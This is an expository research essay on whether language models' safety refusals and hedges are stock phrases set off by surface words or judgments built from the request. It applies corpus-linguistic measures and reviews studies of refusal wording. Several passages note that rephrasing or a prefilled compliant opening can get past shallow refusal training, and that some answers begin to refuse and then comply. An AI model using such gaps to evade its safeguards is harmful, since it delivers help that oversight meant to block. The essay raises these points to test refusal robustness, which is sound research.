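# Formulaic versus compositional safety behavior in fine-tuned language models

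## What formulaic and compositional mean for a refusal or a hedge

Companies train large language models to refuse dangerous requests and hedge doubtful claims, often in very repetitive wording. Many refusals open with some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and much cautious advice ends by sending the reader to a professional. This behavior may be formulaic, meaning that certain words in a request trigger a stock phrase. Or it may be compositional, meaning that the model constructs its response from a judgment of what the request asks for, in which case the behavior should persist when the wording or circumstances change. The difference matters for safety because a user can accidentally bypass a formulaic response by wording a request differently.

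*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) compares two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The first was trained on ordinary safety data. When asked how to blow up a house, it answered "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide information on how to cause harm", and explained that such information could have harmful consequences. Kim and Kim call the opening the refusal statement and the explanation the rationale. The same model also declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, with nearly the same apology, and advised caution when handling balloons. The second version was trained on the same refusals with the refusal statements removed. It answered the question about the house by saying that the act was illegal and dangerous, without giving instructions, and it explained how to inflate a balloon. This one pair of examples proves little about models in general, but it shows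 that a model can withhold harmful help without using the stock apology, and can also use that apology to refuse a harmless request.

A hedge, wording that lowers the writer's commitment to a claim, can also be formulaic or compositional. A model may hedge based on the topic, adding a sentence about seeing a doctor to every medical answer, or based on how well supported the particular claim is.

### Tokens, base models and safety tuning

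A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats the computation. The probability of an answer y to a request x is therefore a product over the tokens of the answer:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of each token after the first depends on the part of the answer already written. An apology in the first few tokens makes a refusal likely, while a compliant opening tends to lead to further compliance.

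A base model is trained only to predict text. Given a dangerous question, it may produce an answer, a refusal, or a list of further questions, since all of these appear in its training text. Safety tuning is further training that makes refusal the usual response.

Developers do this tuning in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on requests paired with example answers, including refusals, adjusting its parameters to make each token of the example answer more probable given the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which one people prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly, usually with a penalty for departing far from its original behavior. Direct preference optimization uses similar comparisons but no scoring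 model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the original model.

Supervised fine-tuning copies wording token by token, so if all the refusals in a data set begin alike, the model learns that opening along with the refusal. Kim and Kim found that most refusals in the public data set they used already consisted of a statement followed by a rationale. Preference methods act on whole answers and could in principle let the wording vary, but they don't push a model away from a sentence that already scores well.

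### Two senses of "formulaic"

The usual definition of a formulaic sequence comes from Wray and Perkins (2000), *The functions of formulaic language*. They define it as a string of words or other meaningful elements, with or without gaps, "which is, or appears to be, prefabricated". A speaker stores a prefabricated string and retrieves it whole at the moment of use, without building or analyzing it by grammar. Wood, in *Formulaic Language in Acquisition and Production*, treats this definition as typical of the field and describes both wholly fixed phrases and sentence-building frames such as "I think that X". A refusal with a slot for the thing refused would be such a frame.

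The words "or appears to be" make the definition broad. Researchers can't look into a speaker's memory, so they rely on signs, which can indicate either of two properties. A phrase is formulaic in the language when it is frequent or conventional among the people who speak it, like "salt and pepper". It is formulaic for a speaker when that speaker handles it as a unit, more easily than a string put together on the spot. Myles and Cordier (2016), in *Formulaic Sequence (FS) Cannot Be an Umbrella Term in SLA* (SLA is second language acquisition), object to using one term for both, because researchers then measure one property and draw conclusions about the other. Their example is a learner who produces "you know what I mean" with pauses and a word missing, and so has plainly assembled a conventional phrase piece by piece. Cutler (2021), in *Paths to formulaicity*, gives the opposite example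 of "I'm an actuary in the finance department", which can become a fixed unit for an actuary who has to say it repeatedly but is a formula for hardly anyone else.

Even native speakers do not treat every common string as a unit. Myles and Cordier describe a 2004 dictation experiment in which native speakers failed to reproduce some frequent word clusters as wholes. There is also some doubt about whether speakers store phrases as unanalyzed wholes, because the parts of a set phrase stay active while a person says it. In experiments that Cutler reviews, the idiom "hit the road" primed the word "road" (made it quicker to produce), and the word primed the idiom. Myles and Cordier therefore use a weaker definition, in which a sequence is formulaic for a speaker if it has a processing advantage, whether the speaker stores it whole or has only made it automatic.

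The weaker definition also suits language models better. A model never retrieves a sentence whole, and computes each token of "I'm sorry, but I can't" separately. The nearest counterpart to a processing advantage is a run of tokens in which, once the first has appeared, each of the others is almost certain. This is a property of the model's probabilities, whereas a count of how often the sentence appears in a thousand answers describes only its output. It is easy to confuse the two, which is the mistake Myles and Cordier complain of. A high count does not establish that the phrase is a unit inside the model, still less that no other computation lies behind it.

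The linguist John Sinclair contrasted two accounts of how speakers choose words. *Lexical phrases syllabus and materials design* quotes his account of open choice, in which a text is a row of slots and "virtually any word can occur" in each. The other is the idiom principle, which Wray (2013), in *Formulaic language*, traces to a 1987 report. It holds that speakers have a large number of "semi-preconstructed phrases that constitute single choices". Sinclair (2001), in *Lexical Grammar*, gives the example of "out of the corner of my eye", seven words that a speaker selects together to express one idea, peripheral vision. He reports early estimates that as much as 80% of word occurrences result from this kind of joint selection.

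If that is roughly right, people talk in prefabricated pieces most of the time, and nobody concludes that they don't mean what they say. The idiom principle concerns how many choices a speaker makes in producing a string of words, not what those choices are based on. A model may well produce a refusal statement as a single choice, but that choice could depend on a full reading of the request or on one alarming word.

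### Compositional behavior and dispositions

Compositional behavior is behavior assembled from separable parts that recombine correctly in new cases. In a refusal the parts are a judgment of the request, a stance toward it (help, help in part, decline) and a reason. A notation from Kim and Kim turns this into something testable. They treat a request x as carrying two signals,

φ(x) = φ_sem(x) + φ_surf(x),

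where φ_sem is what the user wants and φ_surf is the pattern of words on the surface. They offer the sum as a way of thinking and do not suppose that a network keeps the two apart. If refusal is compositional it should depend on φ_sem. An experimenter can then reword a harmful request, which changes the surface and keeps the intent, and the refusal should stay. Changing "house" to "balloon" does nearly the reverse, and there the refusal should go.

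Readers can easily tell the parts of a refusal apart, but this doesn't guarantee that the model computes them separately. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts research on how people say no into a coding scheme with three layers. The first layer, action, records whether the answer delivers what the user asked for. The second records the reason for declining, which can be none, a lack of ability, the provider's policy, or the wrongness of the act. The third covers how the refusal is worded, including adjuncts such as apologies and offers of other help, which accompany a refusal but aren't refusals themselves. Two of the authors independently coded 100 answers and agreed on the action and reason for every one.

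Li and colleagues code the action by what the answer delivers, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or the reverse. In the 77 refusals in their validation set, neither the human labels nor the judge model's labels included any hedge softening the refusal itself. Refusing and hedging need separate measurements, even though they can look like the same cautious manner.

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across a range of conditions, including unobserved ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) begins with a simple analysis, in which an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about. Fragile glass, for example, would break if struck. Philosophers have found two kinds of counterexample. Packing material can stop a fragile glass from breaking when struck, which *masks* a disposition the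 glass still has. A sturdy styrofoam dish will break when struck if someone who hates the sound of styrofoam responds by tearing it up, which *mimics* a disposition the dish lacks.

Both cases have counterparts in language models. In about 2% of the answers that Li and colleagues collected, an error message showed that a safety filter had blocked the request. This looks much like a refusal to the user, but the model itself may have had no tendency to refuse. Masking is harder to identify. A tester can supply the first words of an answer, a technique called prefilling, and the model may go on to comply. In that case, the supplied words may be suppressing an intact tendency to refuse, or the tendency may only ever have covered answers that the model began itself. Some philosophers take the second view of the packed glass, holding that it is disposed to break only when struck without its packing.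 An engineer doesn't need to settle that dispute if every claim that a model "tends to refuse" states the conditions under which it holds.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that approved answers alone cannot establish a disposition, because different internal organizations can produce the same output. One has to show that the disposition stays stable under perturbation, unfamiliar inputs and changed incentives. Zare requires much more for character, including a self-model and a continuous history, but a disposition in the thin sense, like the glass's, requires none of these additions. Asking the model is not enough either, because *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found a considerable gap between the values that models report and the behavior they reveal.

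Persistence also comes in degrees. *EigenBench* (2025) tested five language models under each of five instructed personas, including a utilitarian and a corporate one, and compared their scores on a measure of values. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance and the underlying model for the other 21%. The test did not concern refusals, but it suggests that a tendency can be real and still affect behavior less than a short instruction does.

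### What each account predicts

In their pure forms the two accounts disagree about five things that researchers can observe.

| Observation | If a surface cue sets off a stock phrase | If the refusal expresses a judgment of the request |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording | The same few sentences recur whatever the request | Wording, at least in the reason, changes with the request |
| Position in the answer | Everything hangs on the first few tokens | Later parts of the answer also steer away from harm |
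| Rewording | Refusal comes and goes with alarming words | Refusal follows the meaning |
| Displaced opening | The model carries on from a compliant start | The model turns back once the harm is plain |
| Fit of reason to request | The reason is generic, or wrong for the case | The reason identifies what is wrong with this request |

Some of these observations are better evidence than others. Variety of wording is probably the weakest guide, because a model can judge soundly whether to comply or refuse and still use the same sentence for every refusal. Position is a better guide but still ambiguous. Researchers call safety alignment shallow when tuning changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens. But the model processes the entire request before it writes anything, so a decision that shows in the first token may still be a good one. An early decision cannot by itself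 help once the opening has gone wrong, which is why the displaced opening needs its own test.

Rewording requests separates the formulaic and compositional accounts most clearly, if the tester both changes the words while keeping the meaning and changes the meaning while keeping the words similar. The second kind of change is needed because a model that refuses everything would also refuse every disguised version of a harmful request.

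How well a stated reason fits the request can be a misleading guide to how the model reached its decision. A model may refuse because of one word and then write a fluent reason, as with the advice about balloons, or it may assess the request well and explain its decision badly. In an example from Kim and Kim, the same request has two possible answers, "Counterfeiting money is illegal" and a vaguer version in which only "this kind of behavior" is called illegal. The vaguer version would fit thousands of other requests, so a rationale can be as formulaic as an apology.

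A formulaic hedge should appear whenever a certain topic comes up, and should be equally strong whether the model is usually right or usually wrong about that topic. A compositional hedge, which the model builds from an estimate of its own reliability, should be more frequent or stronger where the model makes more errors.

### Fixed wording and weak control

Refusals can be repetitive, shallow, both or neither, so repetition alone does not show that they are shallow.

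| | Weak control of behavior | Robust control of behavior |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed wording** | One stock sentence, which alarming words set off and a rephrasing removes | One stock sentence, which appears whenever the request is harmful, however the user puts it |
| **Varied wording** | Fresh refusals with particular reasons, which vanish under a new phrasing or a displaced opening | Fresh refusals with particular reasons, which hold under both |

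People occupy all four cells. Wray describes a 1976 study of American children learning what to say at the door on Halloween, which found that a child need not understand the makeup of the phrase as long as they say it at the right moment. The child's wording is fixed, with little understanding behind it. A pharmacist who tells every customer "I'm sorry, I can't give you that without a prescription" also uses fixed wording, but no rephrasing of the request will get the pills. A man who invents a new excuse each time his brother asks for money, but gives in on the third request, varies his wording without holding to his refusal. Their sister refuses to lend the brother money every time, and she gives him a relevant explanation in different words each time.

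Training can also, at least in principle, change the wording of refusals independently of the conditions that trigger them. A developer could replace the one apology in a data set with fifty paraphrases and leave the requests unchanged, and the model might learn fifty responses to the same alarming words. Another developer could keep the single apology, pair it with harmful requests in many disguises, and include harmless requests that use the same vocabulary. That model would still refuse in the same words, but it would be much better at recognizing when to refuse.

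Fixed wording could still cause shallow refusals. Kim and Kim argue that repeating a fixed refusal statement across the training data encourages the model to associate the statement with surface cues. An experiment can test whether fixed wording has this effect only if "formulaic" does not already mean "shallow".

No single study seems to have applied the full set of methods from corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of text, to the output of safety-tuned models. The closest studies are on related topics. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, used corpus-based discourse analysis on chatbot refusals and found that after a contrite opening they tend to turn to what is "important" and "not appropriate". Jiang and Hyland (2024), in *Does ChatGPT argue like students?*, examined recurrent word strings in argumentative essays. Wilson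 and Rose (2025), in *A genre, scoring and authorship analysis of AI-generated and human-written refusal emails*, judged refusals by ChatGPT and Gemini more formulaic and less nuanced than human ones, but these were business letters that did not involve safety. Evidence on control comes mainly from machine-learning researchers, who seldom count phrases. Arguing for either account therefore requires combining measurements that different researchers made on different models.

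## How corpus linguistics measures formulaic wording

Corpus linguists judge how formulaic a text is by several criteria rather than a single score. They count how often a string of words recurs, estimate how strongly its words are associated, or ask whether a given community of speakers would use it. Ellis (2012), in *Formulaic Language and Second Language Acquisition*, calls these criteria frequency, association and native norms, and they pick out different phrases. "Good to see you" is frequent. "Blue moon" is rare, but its two words are strongly associated. A learner of English may write "make my homework" often and fluently, but native speakers don't say it.

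### Lexical bundles

A lexical bundle is a string of words, usually three or four, that recurs above a set rate and in a set number of texts. Aybek and Can (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Lexical Bundles in Academic Writings*, quote the standard definition from the linguist Douglas Biber and his colleagues: "recurrent expressions, regardless of their idiomaticity, and regardless of their structural status". A bundle therefore need not be an idiom or even a complete phrase. To find bundles, a program lists every string of the chosen length, overlapping ones included, and turns each count into a rate:

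rate per million words = 1,000,000 × count ÷ number of words in the corpus

Researchers often set the frequency cutoff between 10 and 40 occurrences per million words, and also require the string to appear in a minimum number of different texts, such as five. This dispersion cutoff excludes strings that are frequent only because one author or one document repeats them. It is especially useful for language models, which sometimes get stuck in loops. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, found that a small Llama 3 base model used the name "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because a single document repeated it 308 times. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, found that one of the ten most frequent four-word strings in their machine-written Czech corpus was the word for "against" repeated four times, because a Gemini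 model had malfunctioned in the middle of one text.

Frequency is easy to compute and hard to dispute. But Ellis points out that a frequency cutoff admits strings such as "and of the", which recur only because their words are common, and excludes the rare idiom "raining cats and dogs". Overlapping strings also inflate the list. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" contains five four-word strings, all of which will pass the cutoff if the sentence does. Small variations can also split one phrase into several entries. The second and third most frequent four-word strings in the human Czech corpus both mean "I think that" and differ only in the length of one vowel.

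Refusals are short, so even a few hundred of them make a small corpus. For example, 250 refusals of 20 words each contain 5,000 words, and a string that occurs once among them has a rate of 200 per million words. That is well above any usual cutoff, so the cutoff excludes nothing and only the dispersion requirement can exclude any strings. For refusals, the share of answers that contain a string is therefore a more sensible measure than its rate per million.

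### Mutual information, log-likelihood and delta P

Association measures compare how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. The following example is invented. In a corpus of 100,000 words, "cannot" occurs 400 times, "fulfill" 260 times, and "cannot fulfill" 250 times. Every position in the corpus then falls into one of four cells:

| | Next word is "fulfill" | Next word is something else | Total |
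|---|---|---|---|
| **"cannot"** | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| **Any other word** | 10 | 99,590 | 99,600 |
| **Total** | 260 | 99,740 | 100,000 |

If the two words had nothing to do with each other, the expected count E of the pair would be 400 × 260 ÷ 100,000 = 1.04. Mutual information (MI) is the logarithm of the ratio between the observed count O and this expected count:

MI = log₂(O ÷ E) = log₂(250 ÷ 1.04) ≈ 7.9 bits

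Each bit is a doubling, so 7.9 bits means the pair occurs about 240 times as often as it would by chance. There is some evidence that MI matters to speakers. Ellis describes experiments with academic phrases in which MI was the main influence on how easily native speakers processed a phrase, while frequency was the main influence for non-native speakers.

Mutual information (MI) measures how strongly two words are associated, not whether the association is statistically significant. It also favors rare words. If two words each occur only once in the corpus, side by side, the pair has an expected count of 0.00001 and an MI of 16.6 bits, twice the score of "cannot fulfill".

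A less familiar problem is that MI can be low for formulaic text if the corpus contains only refusals. Suppose a model wrote "I cannot fulfill that request" 20,000 times and nothing else, which is about as formulaic as text can be. "Cannot" and "fulfill" would each make up a fifth of all words, so the expected count for the pair would be 4,000 and MI would fall to log₂(5), or 2.3 bits. Researchers who use MI on refusals therefore need to take the expected counts from a broader corpus.

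Log-likelihood measures how confident a researcher can be that the association is not an accident. It uses all four cells of the table:

G² = 2 × Σ O × ln(O ÷ E)

G² for "cannot fulfill" is about 2,880. Chance alone would produce a value above 10.8 less than once in a thousand times, so the association is certainly real. But G² depends on both the strength of an association and the amount of evidence for it. If every count in the table were divided by ten, MI would stay at 7.9 bits but G² would drop to 288. Gries (2020) therefore lists separating frequency from strength among the improvements that association measures need. The test also treats each occurrence as independent, which is doubtful when one model wrote 250 answers to similar requests.

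Both MI and G² are symmetric, giving one number for the pair whichever word comes first in the calculation. Gries (2013), in *50-something years of work on collocations*, argues that real attraction between words often runs more strongly in one direction, and proposes a measure from research on associative learning, delta P (ΔP). It is the difference between the probability of one word when the other is present and its probability when the other is absent:

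ΔP forward = 250/400 − 10/99,600 ≈ 0.62

ΔP backward = 250/260 − 150/99,740 ≈ 0.96

In this corpus, almost every "fulfill" comes right after "cannot", but only five in eight uses of "cannot" are followed by "fulfill". In the corpus that repeats a single sentence, where MI was misleadingly low, ΔP is 1 in both directions.

Forward ΔP resembles a language model's next-token probability, but it uses only the preceding word as context, so it does not by itself identify where a longer formula begins and ends. A researcher can chain the values for "I can't", "can't help" and "help with", but still has to decide whether the unit is "can't help with that", the whole apology, or a frame with an open slot.

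### Phrase frames

A phrase frame is a recurrent string with one open slot, and a researcher describes it by its fillers: how many different ones there are, and how evenly the uses spread over them. Ecologists face the same task when they describe the species in a forest, and Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, borrow two of their formulas for the study of language:

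Shannon entropy: H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Simpson index: D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of uses that go to filler i. Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is 0 if the slot always takes the same word, and its maximum is log₂ of the number of fillers, reached when all fillers are equally common. The Simpson index is the probability that two uses picked at random have different fillers. It is less sensitive to rare fillers than entropy is.

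Real counts of refusals show how these figures can mislead. Chae, Jin and Kim (2025), in *From Threat to Tool*, gave 2,000 harmful prompts to a tuned Llama 3.1 model and listed the ten commonest five-word openings of its safe answers. The top three all fit the frame "I can't * that request". The slot takes "accommodate" 249 times, "fulfill" 246 times and "support" 180 times, 675 uses in total. The shares are 0.369, 0.364 and 0.267, so

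H = 0.531 + 0.531 + 0.509 ≈ 1.57 bits

The maximum entropy for three fillers is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The frame has only three verbs across 675 answers, but it reaches 99% of that maximum because it uses them about equally. Reported alone, the percentage would make the model's refusals seem remarkably varied. The effective number of fillers, 2^H, where H is the entropy, is 2.97 here and is much harder to misread.

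The list includes only ten openings, so it may omit rarer verbs. If it omitted 20 verbs, each used once, including them would raise the number of fillers from 3 to 23 but raise entropy only from 1.57 to 1.84 bits. Entropy as a percentage of its maximum would fall from 99% to 41%, even though the model's wording would be slightly more varied. A study of refusals should therefore report the number of fillers, the number of uses and the entropy in bits, and be cautious about reporting entropy as a percentage.

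The results also depend on the choice of frame. "I can't help with that" is in the same list, with 93 uses, but it does not fit the frame, even though a reader would say it serves the same purpose. A looser frame such as "I can't *" would include it, but would also include unrelated phrases such as "I can't wait".

### Part-of-speech templates

Even looser patterns ignore the words themselves. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replace each word with its part of speech and look for recurring sequences of tags. Formally, if T is a sequence of tokens and f is a function that maps it to something more abstract, a template is any subsequence of f(T) that occurs at least τ times. In practice, they used sequences of four to eight tags and kept the 100 most frequent in each corpus. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive"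 and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share almost no words but have the same template: determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun.

They then compute three figures:

- The compression ratio is the size of the whole tag sequence divided by its size after an ordinary file-compression program has shrunk it. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means low variety.
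- The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template.
- Templates per token is the average number of templates in a text divided by the average number of words.

A template would group the Llama refusals with all three verbs under one pattern: pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, determiner, noun. (Taggers split "can't" into a modal verb and an adverb.) But "I will gladly answer that question" has the same tags. A template can show that a model's sentences share a structure, but it can't distinguish a refusal from an offer of help.

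Shaib and colleagues measured nine tuned models on three summarizing tasks. The table shows some of their results for six-tag templates, with the template rate first and templates per token in parentheses.

| Source of text | Film reviews | Medical evidence | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries | 46.4% (0.040) | 83.3% (0.049) | 36.0% (0.013) |
| Documents to summarize | 29.3% (0.001) | 98.5% (0.021) | 98.4% (0.020) |
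| OLMo-7B | 97.0% (0.041) | 74.0% (0.030) | 91.2% (0.025) |
| Llama-3-70B | 99.2% (0.151) | 99.5% (0.030) | 83.2% (0.024) |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% (0.041) | 95.7% (0.011) | 91.0% (0.026) |

In the headline comparison, on film reviews, 95% of model outputs contain a template, against 38% of human texts. The human figure averages the human-written summaries with the documents the models had to summarize, which are much less templated. The gap is still wide against human summaries alone, but part of it comes from length, because a longer text has more chances to contain a template. Per token, OLMo and GPT-4o use templates at about the same rate as the human summarizers of film reviews, while Llama-3-70B uses nearly four times as many.

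The other two columns give more reason for caution about the claim that models are more repetitive than people. Journalists wrote the news articles, and 98.4% of those contain a template, a higher rate than for any of the nine models. In the medical task, seven of the nine models used fewer templates per token than the human experts, who were writing in a genre with strict conventions. The news summaries support the claim best, since all nine models used at least roughly twice as many templates per token as people did.

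### Phrases in model prose

Results from counting actual phrases are less uniform than the template rates. Jiang and Hyland compared three-word bundles in ChatGPT's argumentative essays with those in essays by British A-level students. ChatGPT used fewer bundles overall. It relied more on bundles built around nouns and prepositions, which are used for abstract description and signposting, and less on those that express the writer's stance or degree of certainty. Its bundles also had a higher type/token ratio, which is the number of different bundles divided by their total occurrences. Jiang and Hyland take this as a sign that ChatGPT's bundles are "more rigid and formulaic".

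That reading is questionable, because a higher type/token ratio ordinarily indicates more variety, with each string recurring less often. The ratio also tends to rise as the number of occurrences falls, and ChatGPT had fewer bundles to begin with. Its essays may well be formulaic in another way, such as using bundles for a narrow range of functions. Aybek and Can found something similar in Turkish learners of English, who used fewer bundles for recognized functions than native writers did but overused a small set of them.

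Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, computed the ratio for all four-word strings, not only the frequent ones, in two corpora of 8 million tokens each. The ratio was 0.688 for model text and 0.887 for human text, so the model text was more repetitive. The string "one of the most" occurred 2,787 times in the model corpus and 870 times in the human one. Massaro's smaller samples show that corpus size strongly affects the ratio. A ChatGPT memoir of about 31,000 tokens has a ratio of 0.756, higher than the large model corpus, and an excerpt of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*, an American autobiography, reaches 0.989. Comparing the short ChatGPT memoir with a large enough human corpus could therefore make model text look less repetitive than human writing.

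### Tuned models compared with base models

To tell whether tuning causes a difference between model and human writing, researchers also need to measure the base model, which might differ from people in the same way. Reinhart and colleagues did this with Llama 3, for which Meta released both base and tuned versions. They gave each model roughly the first 500 words of 12,000 human texts, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author wrote next. The tuned models, including GPT-4o, used participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") at two to five times the human rate, and GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did. The Llama base models were much closer to human rates for both grammar and vocabulary.

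Milička and colleagues did much the same with 500 samples of British English and more than a dozen models. The phrase "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words in the machine-written corpus and never in the human one. Since the human corpus has only about a million words, the true human rate could be up to about three per million, but the machine rate would still be at least fifty times higher. Tuned models produce most of the occurrences, while base models use the phrase rarely or not at all. Models from different companies use it too, and Milička and colleagues suggest that developers spread such formulas by training their models on text that other models wrote.

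Stock phrases seem to come largely from tuning, but models may learn sentence patterns earlier. Shaib and colleagues searched a sample of OLMo's pretraining data, the text it learned from before any tuning, and found 75% of the templates that the tuned model produces, compared with 34% of randomly chosen tag sequences. OLMo already predicted templated text better than other text at the first saved checkpoint of its training. Tuning could still make a model use an old pattern more often. To check this, Shaib and colleagues would have had to count templates in the base model's output as well.

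Other comparisons are harder to interpret. Gude and colleagues had models write the opening paragraphs of news stories and found that newer tuned models had less varied grammar, and much less varied vocabulary, than base models from 2023. But these were different models of different ages, and the base models continued a text while the tuned ones followed written instructions. A model can also use many different words and still repeat phrases. Newer models don't always have a less varied vocabulary, either. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT-4.5 had a more diverse vocabulary than older ChatGPT models but was less like human writers.

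Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, compared eight pairs of Llama and Gemma models, each a base model and its tuned version. The models took over one speaker's part in 707 everyday dialogues, and Eberstadt measured how often their replies reused grammatical rules from the human turn just before. The tuned version reused more in all eight pairs, with odds about 1.6 times those of the base version. But tuned replies also contained more grammatical structure, which gave them more chances to overlap with any text. When Eberstadt held the number of different rules in the reply constant, the effect reversed, and the tuned models' odds fell to about 0.6 times those of the base models.

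### Controls for a study of refusals

Hardly any of this evidence concerns refusals. Reinhart and colleagues discarded them as unusable, and Milička and colleagues removed them from the cleaned version of their corpus, although the raw files still contain them. Researchers studying refusals would have to collect their own material, and could use the results above to decide what to control for.

The model's refusals must be compared with human refusals. Any collection of refusals will look formulaic next to newspapers or novels, as the medical summaries did, because people also say "I'm sorry, but" when they decline requests. The best comparison would use answers of similar length from people turning down the same requests that the model received. The choice of people also affects the result, since call-center staff often read from a script and a comparison with them might make the model's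 wording look spontaneous.

Researchers need a baseline from the untuned model to draw any conclusions about what causes formulaic wording. *Artificial Epanorthosis (2026)*, which studies language models' fondness for correcting a statement in order to stress it, acknowledges that its counts of human and tuned text cannot show where the habit comes from because it has no base model for comparison. A baseline for refusals takes some effort to obtain because base models seldom refuse. Researchers can sample many answers and keep the refusals, but they have to identify these by what the answer does, as Li and colleagues' coding scheme does. Searching for "I'm sorry" and "I can't" would select refusals that contain stock phrases, making the base model's refusals look more formulaic than they are.

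Samples must match in both the number of refusals and the number of words, because type/token ratios, G², counts of fillers and template rates all shift with the amount of text. Researchers can draw equal numbers of refusals at random, cut each to the same length, and repeat the draw many times. Cutting keeps the opening of a refusal but can remove the reasons that follow, so the reasons need a separate count. For vocabulary, Milička and colleagues instead average the type/token ratio over a sliding window of 100 words, but many refusals are shorter than that.

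Finally, all the models should run at the same sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before the software picks a token. At 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. When Shaib and colleagues had OLMo generate text from an empty prompt, the compression ratio was 5.81 at the default setting and 702.8 when the software always took the most probable token, presumably because the same prompt kept producing the same text. The setting hardly mattered in film summaries, where about 97% of outputs contained a template at every temperature tried.

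A temperature of 0 can also distort the comparison with base models. Milička and colleagues found that an older base model, davinci-002, tended to repeat whole sentences at that setting, which would make it appear more formulaic than a tuned model for reasons unrelated to refusing. A temperature of 1 is better for the main comparison. Sampling several answers to each request makes it possible to separate variation between requests from variation between answers to the same request.

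## What counts of refusal wording show

The two largest counts of refusal wording measure how repetitive refusals are and what they contain, but neither compares models with people who turn down the same requests. In the earlier count, *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), nine models received 510 harmful or otherwise unsuitable prompts, and the researchers counted how the answers began. A typical model began about half its answers with the same phrase. The share ran from 26% for GPT-4o to 63% for one version of Llama 3, and GPT-4o's figure is low mainly because "I'm sorry" and "I'm really sorry" count as separate openings. Each model's three most common openings covered between 60% (GPT-4o) and 93% (Claude 3 Opus) of its answers. These are shares of all answers, including harmful ones, so the shares among refusals are probably somewhat higher. GPT models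 mostly began with "I'm sorry", Claude with "I apologize" and Llama 3 with "I cannot".

Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that uniform refusals make a model more secure, since Claude 3 Opus had the most uniform openings and the highest refusal rate, 94.5%. Results from the other eight models give this conclusion little support. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused more often than two Vicuna models (open chat models built on Llama) but had more varied openings, and across all nine models the correlation between uniformity and refusal rate is only about 0.2. Some correlation would arise anyway, because a model that refuses more has more answers that begin with a refusal phrase. The researchers also fine-tuned three models on 50 of each model's own refusals, rewritten to share one opening. The refusal rate rose in eight of nine runs, by up to 5.5 points. But they trained no comparison model on the same refusals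 with their original openings, so the extra training on refusals could explain the gain.

Their labels for the answers are more informative, because one label covers answers that start to refuse and then comply. Of the 555 answers that gave users what they asked for, 250 started to refuse first, so nearly half of the unsafe answers would look like refusals to anyone who read only the first few words.

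### Reasons and wording in newer models

Li and colleagues coded whole answers on their three layers of action, reason and wording. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 12 models and also ran four of those models in a reasoning mode, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They count each reasoning mode as a separate model, which gives 16 models and 3,200 answers. The prompts came from a safety benchmark and real chatbot conversations and cover 14 categories of harm, including violent crime, defamation and specialized advice.

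GPT-5.5 did the coding, following the codebook that the human coders used and 25 worked examples. Li and colleagues checked it against the 100 answers that two of them had coded by hand. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5.5 matched the human label for action on 95 of 100 answers. But most of the answers were refusals, so chance would produce about 65% agreement, and κ is 0.86. κ for the reason label is also 0.86. Among the wording features, κ is 0.93 for apologies and 0.79 for calling the request wrong, but only about 0.6 for giving the user other help and for suggesting a more ethical alternative. A second judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, found only 6 of the 20 ethical suggestions that people had marked.

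The models refused 77% of the time. They gave a moral or legal reason in 70% of these refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited the provider's rules in 6% and claimed a lack of ability in 1%. These rates differed greatly between the older and newer models. GPT-4o and the two Llama 3.1 models, the oldest in the main comparison, produced 390 of the 567 unexplained refusals. The other models gave no reason in only 9% of their refusals and a moral or legal reason in 84%.

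The table shows how often each feature appears in a model's refusals when reasoning mode is off. An implicit refusal contains no direct "I can't" or "I won't", so the reader has to infer the refusal from wording such as "I don't feel comfortable".

| Model | No reason | Apology | Calls request wrong | Implicit | Offers other help | Gives other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 94% | 4% | 10% | 4% | 7% |
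| GPT-5 | 23% | 40% | 55% | 2% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 4% | 61% | 2% | 85% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 40% | 88% | 20% | 76% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 0% | 78% | 4% | 56% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 1% | 82% | 1% | 71% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 4% | 91% | 5% | 13% | 67% |
| Grok 4.20 | 10% | 25% | 78% | 6% | 56% | 33% |
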